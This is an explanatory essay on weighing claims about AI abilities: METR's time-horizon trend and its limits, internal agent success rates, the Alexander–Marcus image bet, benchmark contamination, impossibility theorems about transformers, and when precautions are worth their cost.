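METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. An S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, fits badly because METR has seen no slowdown. But METR notes that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and that tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The chart can't show whether growth will level off, so anyone who expects it to continue needs to know what causes it.

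One possible cause of the faster growth is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for correct results. Developers could afford to multiply the computing used for it many times over while it was only a small share of the budget. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of the spending.

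In an investigation inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, admits that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released and on a report from which Anthropic removed some of the key findings.

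The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the same acceleration. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If spending is the cause, progress will slow when companies can't keep raising it. If AI systems are speeding up the research themselves, progress could continue or accelerate without a matching rise in budgets. The past trend alone gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

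### Is this task on the line?

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of task, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The METR note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

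METR found similar exponential growth in the other domains. The time horizon for screen use is 40 to 100 times shorter than for coding, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If screen use improves as fast as coding, doubling every four months, it is about two years behind. A model's failure to book a flight on a website may therefore be due only to this lag.

A task can also be hard for reasons other than its length. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a model succeeded. METR's author still doesn't know why. A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one of them may be far from even. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed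 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model could keep failing a particular two-hour task long after its horizon had passed two hours.

Work that requires judgment is the most disputed case. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where no program can check the answer, which is a reason to expect slower progress there. But these results come from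 a single date, so they don't show a rate of progress.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR test of six models on an open-ended research task: speeding up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster. Each run could cost up to $10,000. The older models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, but they were still bad value at that budget, since METR estimates that people spend roughly $2,500 for each percent.

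### Success rates inside the companies

The best evidence about real research comes from the developers' own records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents scored 35% on the longer tasks in October, compared with 23% in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task they could handle at this level of success more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

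Naam reaches a gloomier conclusion because he looks at the 80% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He calculates that it is only about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents, even after he adjusts the figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible assignments, and about nine minutes for Google's. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. People had expected an up to tenfold gap, because METR's testers don't know the code as well as a company's own staff do. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted.

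Both findings can be true if agents have been improving on long tasks while still failing too many short ones. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern on METR's own benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon set a record, while its 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as that of older models. Part of this gap may come from how METR fits its curve. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so better results on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% figure.

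Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports a weakness in OpenAI's records. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change. If they learn to delegate the jobs agents are good at, success rates rise even if the agents don't improve. If they delegate harder jobs as the agents improve, the rates understate the progress. The overall success rate of 46% is also a poor basis for predicting success at particular types of work, because agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the tasks of writing code for inference, the part of the system that runs a finished model.

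### Forecasts that missed

The argument from progress has a good record against predictions that scaling would stop working. In 2020, Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the gains from GPT-3's size had surprised most people, including him. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. When GPT-4 came out, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that the new model solved 15 problems from Marcus that had exposed failures in GPT-3. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

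Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong, mostly about dates. Naam recalls that in the fast scenario of *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast, by late 2026 models would complete software tasks that take people months. The forecasters have since revised it. In another case, experts predicted that 27% of novices would finish a set of laboratory tasks with a language model's help, but only 5% did.

We can't calculate a success rate for either side from these examples. People remember and republish the forecasts that failed most embarrassingly, and nobody has collected all the ones that came true. Many forecasts also can't be scored. For example, a defender of the "not smart" prediction could say that any new ability was already present in GPT-3 in a weaker form.

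### Five pictures and a hundred dollars

One well-documented bet shows how much the exact terms matter. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often mixed up the parts of a scene. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander expected that a few more months of research would fix most such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that the failure showed that the model lacked an internal model of the world, and bet him $100.

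Alexander and his opponent agreed on five prompts, such as "a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert". The best image generator available on 1 June 2025 would make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if at least three prompts had at least one picture that was right in every detail. If they disagreed, Gwern would decide.

In September 2022 Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had won him his bet on compositionality by getting three prompts right. Readers protested, and a team of professional image labellers under Edwin Chen accepted only one of the three. In one picture, a robot replaced the farmer, and its basketball was more orange than red. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023, but none did. Google's Imagen 3 came closer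 in late 2024. Alexander graded its December pictures only after the bet had ended, and judged that it got three of the five prompts right. Another blogger gave it four in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*.

| Date | Image generator | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
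| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 or 4, depending on the judge |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that Gwern agreed he had won. Alexander was right about the direction and the deadline he bet on, but his estimate of "a few months" was wrong.

The bet tested whether a generator could ever draw these scenes, not how reliably it could. A generator with an independent 10% chance of getting each picture right would have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten attempts at a prompt. It would then have about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts, which was enough to win the bet. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, getting all five right on the first try.

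In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus concedes that Alexander won but denies that image generators have mastered *compositionality*, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. He predicts that such mistakes will still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027, and he blames limits he thinks are built into language models.

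Marcus and Alexander disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find lots of reasoning failures within a day of getting GPT-4. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined because he expected them to succeed. He claimed that the next model would fix particular mistakes. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, had called that true as far as it goes. Alexander's prediction that old failures would disappear and Marcus's prediction that people would find new ones both came true.

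### Named failures get fixed

Marcus's best point is that the five prompts had been public for three years. Developers can add any known problem to the training data, so success on a famous prompt may show only that somebody worked on it. But he offers no evidence that OpenAI trained on these five, and he reports that GPT-4o also correctly drew a scene he had made up himself, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. At least some of the progress therefore carried over to unpublished scenes.

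The same worry applies to benchmarks. Fodor cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes the scores worse predictors of how they will do on other tasks. He describes a study in which models' benchmark scores doubled after training on practice questions from those benchmarks, while training on some benchmarks made the models worse at others.

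AI companies now treat METR's time horizon as a target. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing to outdo each other's scores. *How to game the METR plot* observes that only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could therefore raise its score unintentionally by training on similar problems. One reader replied that the evidence for exponential growth also includes six years of earlier models and similar trends in other data. That is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't show that any one company's latest score is reliable.

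Test builders also choose problems that models will probably solve soon. METR says in its note that its staff, like most benchmark developers, mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. This is reasonable, because a test that every model fails for ten years measures nothing during that time. But when models pass such a test within two years, this confirms its builders' guess and doesn't show that models learn to do tasks in general that quickly.

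Suppose that models have 1,000 distinct weaknesses and critics publish 50 of them. Two years later, developers have fixed 45 of the published weaknesses and 190 of the 950 unpublished ones. Someone who judges progress by the published list will conclude that 90% of the weaknesses are gone, but developers have fixed only 23.5% of the total and 20% of the unpublished ones.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* comes close to a real test of this. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models logical proofs to write, check and complete, in a simple notation that a program can verify. OpenAI's o4-mini had reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition exam and beaten the average team of human mathematicians on some FrontierMath problems. On the proofs, it consistently ranked in the bottom half of the models. In one set it got 6% right,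 against 22% for o3, a model it had slightly beaten on the exam. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also report strikingly rapid advances by newer models on several of the proof tasks, though the hardest remain far from solved. Progress did extend to tasks outside the famous benchmarks, but high scores on those benchmarks were a poor guide to how much models had progressed on other tasks.

Critics can also introduce selection bias by trying prompts until one fails. If a model gets 98% of complicated prompts right, someone who tries 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. Counterexamples could therefore remain easy to find even if a model almost never makes mistakes.

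A sealed list of weaknesses would deal with both problems. Critics could write down several hundred weaknesses today, chosen by a fixed rule, show them to nobody, and test a random sample on each new model. The share that disappears each year would be an estimate of progress that neither developers nor critics had skewed. The testers would need to run the models where developers can't keep the prompts, or use each prompt only once.

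### Three doublings

Suppose a model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, and someone claims that AI can't do a certain 96-hour task. If *D* is the doubling time, the wait until the 50% horizon reaches the length of that task is

wait = D × log₂(target length / present horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Three more doublings would bring the horizon to 96 hours. That would take 12 months at one doubling every four months, or 21 months at one every seven, so the horizon would reach 96 hours between February and November 2027.

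The estimate of 12 hours is uncertain, and most people who need the work done will want a better than 50% chance of success. For an 80% chance, the model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, has to reach 96 hours. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 10.7 times its 80% horizon (4 hours 49 minutes against 27 minutes). For Claude Mythos Preview the ratio is at least four, since Naam gives an 80% horizon of about four hours and The Decoder gives a 50% horizon of at least 16.

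| Assumption | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, starting from 12 hours | 3 | 12 months | 21 months |
| The same, if the true horizon is 66 hours | 0.5 | 2 months | 4 months |
| The same, if the true horizon is 5 hours | 4.3 | 17 months | 30 months |
| 80% success, if that horizon is 4 times shorter | 5 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 80% success, if that horizon is 10.7 times shorter | 6.4 | 26 months | 45 months |

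Requiring 80% success can add between eight months and two years, even if the trend continues unchanged. The table also assumes that the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays constant, which Opus 4.5's results give some reason to doubt. In a March 2026 analysis of its own assumptions, METR estimates that correcting for errors in the recorded task lengths could shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, which would add another two to four months. METR stresses that the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

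Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that METR has no time horizons for success rates of 95% or 99%, and METR agrees that it can't supply them. Its note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. Putting Opus 4.5's two published horizons into the formula for the curve gives a 98% horizon of about 22 seconds, but that number is unreliable because a curve with two parameters can't fit the top of the range separately. Some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more, and the chart can't be used to predict when AI will reach it.

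The 96-hour target is also six times the length METR could reliably measure. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update added longer tasks, which helps, but the tasks in the earlier suite are also all self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. According to a METR note, there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's regular feedback. According to the same note, changing one poorly known number in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

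### Making the claims testable

"AI will never do this" and "AI will do this soon" can both survive almost any evidence. Each becomes testable if its author states a date, a task, a setup, a success rate and a probability. Here is an invented example, based on the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues:

> By 31 December 2027, a publicly available model in a general-purpose harness will write papers on 20 unpublished machine-learning questions, with $3,000 and six days per question. Researchers who have worked on the same questions will judge at least ten of the papers acceptable for a top conference.

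An optimist might give this claim a probability of 70% and a sceptic 15%. They can both forecast the same claim because they disagree only about its probability. A common way to score them is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the event happens, the optimist scores 0.09 and the sceptic about 0.72. If it doesn't, the optimist scores 0.49 and the sceptic about 0.02. One result can't show that a forecaster is bad, because events with a 15% chance do happen, but luck matters much less over several dozen such claims.

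Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 has a date, but "easy to find" needs a number. He could predict that the best public image generator will get at least ten of 50 new prompts wrong on the first attempt, with each prompt describing four or five objects with unusual parts. Someone with no stake in the result should write the prompts after the generator's release, so that no developer can have trained on them. The terms should also name a judge, because people can score the same pictures differently. In 2022, Alexander counted three successes in a set of pictures in which Chen counted one.

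Somebody also has to agree to run the test. If nobody spends $60,000 on 20 research projects before the deadline, the sceptic shouldn't win by default, because no model will have failed. The parties can cancel the bet in that case, or pay for the test together in advance.

Forecasters can often learn something before the deadline too. Someone who expects the 50% horizon to grow at a steady rate from 12 to 96 hours in a year must also expect 24 hours after four months and 48 after eight. If the horizon is still 15 hours after eight months, they should lower the forecast's probability then instead of waiting for the year to end. A sceptic who expected no growth should likewise become less confident if the horizon has reached 48 hours by then.

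## Proofs that a kind of system cannot do a task

A mathematical proof can cover models that nobody has built yet, whereas a failed test covers only the models tested. This is why Chan would accept a theorem in place of an empirical trend. A calculator with an eight-digit display can't show 12,345 × 67,890 in full, because the product, 838,102,050, has nine digits. The same is true of any eight-digit calculator built in the future. But the proof places no limit on a calculator with a ninth digit, or on someone who uses an eight-digit one with pencil and paper. Likewise, an impossibility theorem about language models applies to every system that meets its assumptions, however large, and establishes nothing about other systems.

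### Counting the operations behind each token

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that language models can't carry out tasks above a certain complexity. Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks that produce text one token at a time and compare the tokens so far with one another before choosing the next. Sikka and Sikka estimate that this takes about N²·d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the input and d is how many numbers represent each token. The number of operations doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt they gave it, whether the prompt was a question about renewable energy or an equation.

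Their argument has four steps:

1. The model performs about N²·d operations for each token, whatever the question.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, guarantees that such tasks exist.
3. Nothing can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires.
4. The model's answer will therefore be wrong, or right only by accident.

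"Hallucination Stations" concludes that if a prompt of length N contains a task whose number of steps grows like n³ or faster, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one will "unavoidably hallucinate".

The argument works for a model that has to answer in a single token, but the theorem is about the whole response. A model repeats the computation for every token it writes, so the total computation grows with the length of the response. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is listing every string of length k that can be made from two tokens. For k = 10 there are 1,024 strings, so the model writes at least 10,240 tokens and performs the computation at least that many times. They also say a model can't tell how many such strings there are, but answering that doesn't require listing them, because the number is 2ᵏ.

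Their other examples have similar problems. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications, but a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens. By their formula, the model then performs at least 4n⁴·d operations per token, which is more than n³. They also note that checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes if the checker uses no shortcuts. The Held–Karp algorithm, a standard method from 1962, needs roughly 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 420 million, which is less than 1% of the operations Llama performed on 17 tokens. Llama may well be unable to solve the problem, but not because it performs too few operations.

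### Writing out the steps

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups n times. A person follows the swaps in order, but a transformer processes its input largely in parallel, through a fixed number of layers that doesn't grow with n. If it has to answer immediately, it can't solve this problem for every n, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. Writing down the ball's position after each swap makes every step easy, because the transformer then needs only the last position and the next swap.

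Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much such intermediate steps add depends on how fast their number grows with the input length, n.

| Intermediate steps | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that very shallow circuits can solve in parallel |
| In proportion to log n | At most slightly more, with no known problem where the steps help |
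| In proportion to n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, such as following the ball |
| Any power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that is at most some power of n |

Their general result, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with about t intermediate steps. A task that takes a Turing machine n³ steps therefore takes a suitable transformer about n³ intermediate steps, which contradicts Sikka and Sikka's theorem. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a similar proof for circuits and reports experiments in which intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on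 tasks such as combining permutations.

These positive results have assumptions too. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention and let the model's numerical precision grow with the length of the text. Training may not produce the weights they construct, and they acknowledge that running a large model for n² or n³ steps is probably impractical.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape their limit. Their first reason is that each step still does the same limited amount of computation, which is true but ignores that the steps add up. Their second is that developers allow far fewer reasoning tokens than many tasks would need. This is a better objection, and Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove a precise version of it in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*. For any reasonable budget of r steps, where r is at least the input length n, a transformer can't solve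 some problems that it could solve with r^(1+ε) steps, for any ε > 0. Any given budget therefore rules out some problems, though someone can raise it. For example, a transformer with n² steps can't solve everything it could with n^2.2, which for an input of 1,000 tokens means one million steps versus about four million.

### Programs and outside memory

A model that can run programs can get around the limit more easily, by writing a few lines of code that multiply two matrices and letting the computer run them. The limit on computation per token then applies only to writing the code. Sikka and Sikka themselves say that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that covers agents.

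Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that memory and tools can help even when intermediate steps aren't enough. They consider a single transformer that rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits. On very long inputs, its position markers start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero. The transformer then can't distinguish some inputs with different answers, so it can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. This doesn't conflict with Merrill and Sabharwal's result, because their transformer uses more digits for longer inputs.

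Qiao and colleagues then add an external memory and simple tools for reading and writing it. In each round, the model carries out one step of a Turing machine and stores the result. Such an agent can compute anything that any computer can, given enough time and memory. In a small experiment with 1,300 arithmetic expressions, the tools only fetched numbers and stored results, while the model chose each operation and did each calculation. On expressions with 30 operations, the three models tested were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate as agents than when they answered in one go. On short expressions, the agents were sometimes less accurate, since every extra round is another chance to make a mistake.

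### A truth that contradicts every model

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) name five limits that they say persist however large models become. Hallucination has the most general proof of the five. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the proof defines the true answer to the first question as the opposite of the first model's answer, the true answer to the second as the opposite of the second model's, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. The same construction works for an infinite list of models and questions, as long as a computer could generate the list and run each model.

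The proof allows any pattern of answers to count as the truth, including one chosen only to contradict the models. It shows that no model can be right under every such pattern, but it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about capital cities or chemistry.

Their theorem about the halting problem, which is to say whether a given program will ever stop, is more interesting because the correct answers are fixed. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, someone could correct them with a list and have a perfect method, which Turing proved impossible. The model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. The theorem assumes that the model always answers yes or no, so it doesn't apply to one that can say "I don't know".

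They also claim that every model errs on infinitely many inputs under some computable truth, but the printed proof has a slip. Its formula for which model to contradict on question k is k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. Going through the models repeatedly (0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2) would repair it. Even then, infinitely many errors can be very rare. A model that errs only on questions 1, 10, 100 and so on makes seven errors in the first million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the same distinction in its title, between whether errors must occur and how often they do.

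### What the prompt leaves out

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a limit from missing information. Let X be the prompt and Y the output the user wants. The reliability ceiling is

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. Suppose a user wants one of eight equally likely meeting rooms, and the prompt rules out all but two. The uncertainty was three bits and is now one, so R* is 2/3. The best possible model will still pick the right room only half the time, so R* is not itself a success rate.

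The theorem is that no model's output can contain more information about what the user wants, Y, than the prompt does. It holds for models of any design and size, provided the model has no other access to Y. Giving the model the user's calendar would raise the ceiling to 1. Majumdar separates gaps like this, which more context can close, from subjective ones, such as which of two poems is better. The ceiling is already 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, so the theorem gives no reason to expect failure on them.

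### A program that refers to its own judge

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025; FORC 2026) proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer. It is *trusted* if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at *human level* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person can give a provably correct solution.

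Suppose an AI system, A, judges whether programs always finish. The proof constructs a program, G, whose input is another program, P, and a record of A running. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying that P always finishes, G runs P on the same input and returns a different answer from P's. Otherwise, G stops at once.

If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it only runs programs that A has correctly certified. But A can never certify G. If it did, someone could give G a copy of itself and the record of that certification, and G would have to return a different answer from its own, which is impossible. People who trust A can therefore prove that G always finishes, even though A cannot certify it.

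Their proof relies on the assumption that A is accurate, and a second AI system that makes the same assumption could give the same proof. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that developers could train a successor to solve G, although the successor would face a new version of G. They don't claim that people reason better than machines. Their definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since a single unsolved problem disqualifies a system. Hardly any individual would meet it, because other people can prove things that he or she can't.

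### Meaning and form

Bender and Koller make a similar philosophical claim. They argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning because it misses the link between expressions and what speakers intend to convey.

They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns well enough to impersonate one of the people. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never come across bears or sticks, so it has no useful reply.

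As Bowman pointed out, the argument alone doesn't predict how well a model will perform. A prediction needs the further premise that text doesn't contain the information required. That is plausible for the octopus, which has read only two people's messages, but much less so for a model trained on a large part of the web. Bender and Koller did make one such prediction. They found that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could. GPT-3, which came out the same year, could add small numbers. They can still say that GPT-3 doesn't know what "three" means, but a teacher can't use that claim to predict whether GPT-3 can help mark sums.

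The argument implies that a text-only model will lack information that nobody has written down, such as what is in front of the user. It applies less directly to many recent models, because developers also train them on images and the results of running code.

### Four questions to ask of a proof

Readers who can't follow the mathematics of an impossibility proof can still ask four questions about it:

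1. Which system does it describe?
2. Does it concern the worst case or ordinary cases?
3. How large must the task be before the limit matters?
4. Do humans fall under it too?

Small details determine which systems a proof covers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), shows that results change with the type of attention, the numerical precision and the number of intermediate steps. Some proofs use "hard" attention, which uses only the positions with the highest score, while most real models use a softer version that gives every position some weight. Web Directions complains in *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* that headlines drop such assumptions. The essay misquotes Sikka and Sikka's theorem, replacing the condition n < N with d < N. It also says the proofs are almost certainly correct, but the slip in Mohsin and colleagues'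 second theorem is a reason to check.

Most of these theorems concern the worst case. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge this and note that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Majumdar's ceiling instead concerns uncertainty averaged over a whole task, so users will notice it every day if, for example, half the requests for a meeting room are ambiguous.

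Proofs often don't give the input size at which a limit matters, because formulas such as N²·d describe only how the amount of computation grows. For Llama's 17-token prompt, with d at 3,072, N²·d is about 890,000, but the measured number of operations was roughly 123,000 times as high. Theorems about inputs of every length may also matter only for inputs longer than a real model accepts. Kolaitis and Sengupta use 256,000 tokens as an example. Accumulated errors can also make a model fail long before it reaches any proven limit.

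Several of the theorems also apply to humans. A human assistant who receives the same ambiguous message about a meeting room has the same 50% chance of choosing correctly, and nobody can compare 10¹⁷ routes one by one. Such theorems give no reason to think that people will keep an advantage over AI, but they can still matter to an engineer who needs a guarantee that neither people nor machines can give.

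### What happened to perceptrons

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about an early kind of neural network. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. It can't compute *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. To do so with weights a and b and threshold θ, it must output 0 when both inputs are off, so θ is at least 0. It must output 1 when only one is on, so a and b are each greater than θ. Then a + b is greater than 2θ, and so greater than θ. A perceptron that gets those three cases right therefore wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on, however it is trained.

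Minsky and Papert studied stronger versions in which each detector in a first layer covers part of a picture. They proved that such a network can determine whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one detector covers all the dots. Determining whether a figure is in one piece requires detectors that cover more dots as the picture grows.

Minsky and Papert's theorems are correct, but many people took them to show that neural networks in general were a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that this reading became official largely because a rival approach, symbolic AI, had won the field's funding and authority. A network can compute exclusive or with one more layer, in which one unit detects that at least one input is on and another detects that both are. The output turns on only when the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that extra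 layers made networks more powerful. They had no theorem against useful multilayer networks, only what they called an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and they asked researchers to test it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a practical method for training networks with several layers. Today's language models have dozens of layers.

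Asking which system the proofs described would have prevented the mistake, but asking about size would not have, because the simplest perceptron fails with just two inputs. Asking about humans is also useful, because people too need intermediate steps to tell whether a figure is all in one piece. The book's cover shows two similar spiral figures, only one of which is in one piece, and most people have to trace the lines to tell which.

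### When a limit matters in practice

People who think these limits matter can accept all of this and reply that a transformer with unlimited steps may be able to do anything a computer can, but every real system has limited computing resources. Worst-case theorems can also save effort. Since Turing, programmers have known not to look for a tool that detects every endless loop, and have instead built tools that catch many of them and sometimes give no answer.

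Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) offer measurements to support this view in *The Deterministic Horizon*. They gave twelve models puzzles that required putting a row of items into a given order by swapping neighbours. Accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 moves, depending on the model. On puzzles that needed more than 20 moves, the models solved 17% to 42% unaided and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact search program. Encouraging longer reasoning raised scores by about one percentage point. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions raised its score by 0.9 points, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the limit comes from the architecture.

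Their theorem doesn't establish that. It allows a model like GPT-4o to distinguish about 2^18,425 states, while a puzzle with 16 items has only about 2^44, so the proven limit is far above the observed one. They attribute the observed limit to attention that spreads too thin as the reasoning gets longer, and say that rigorously linking this explanation to their theorem is still an open problem. The training experiment used one small model. Within the Llama family, the 50% point rose from 20 moves to 28 as the models grew from 8 to 70 billion parameters, so it isn't the same for all transformers. The newest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.5, and the reasoning models ran at medium effort.

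The measurements are still useful to anyone who builds systems with models like these. If a task consists of dozens of exact steps and a reliable solver exists, the model should call the solver, whether or not a theorem explains why the model fails without one.

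## Decisions that rest on a claim of inability

An engineer choosing between a model and an exact solver can compare their measured success rates without knowing whether the model's limit is permanent. Developers, officials and buyers also have to act before anyone knows for certain what a model can do. How much evidence they need depends on how bad it would be to overestimate or underestimate the model.

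### When precautions are worth their cost

Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help amateurs carry out serious cyberattacks. Let *p* be the probability that it has this ability. Precautions such as monitoring cost *C* whether or not it does. If the model has the ability and the company takes no precautions, the expected damage is *L*. Assume for now that the precautions would prevent all of that damage.

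Without precautions, the average loss is pL. With them, it is C. The precautions are therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

If precautions cost 1 and prevent a loss of 200, they are worth taking when the probability that the model can do the task is above 1/200, or 0.5%. At a probability of 2%, skipping them saves 1 but adds an average loss of 4. The company should then take precautions even though it is 98% sure that the model can't do the task, and taking them would still be the right decision if they proved unnecessary.

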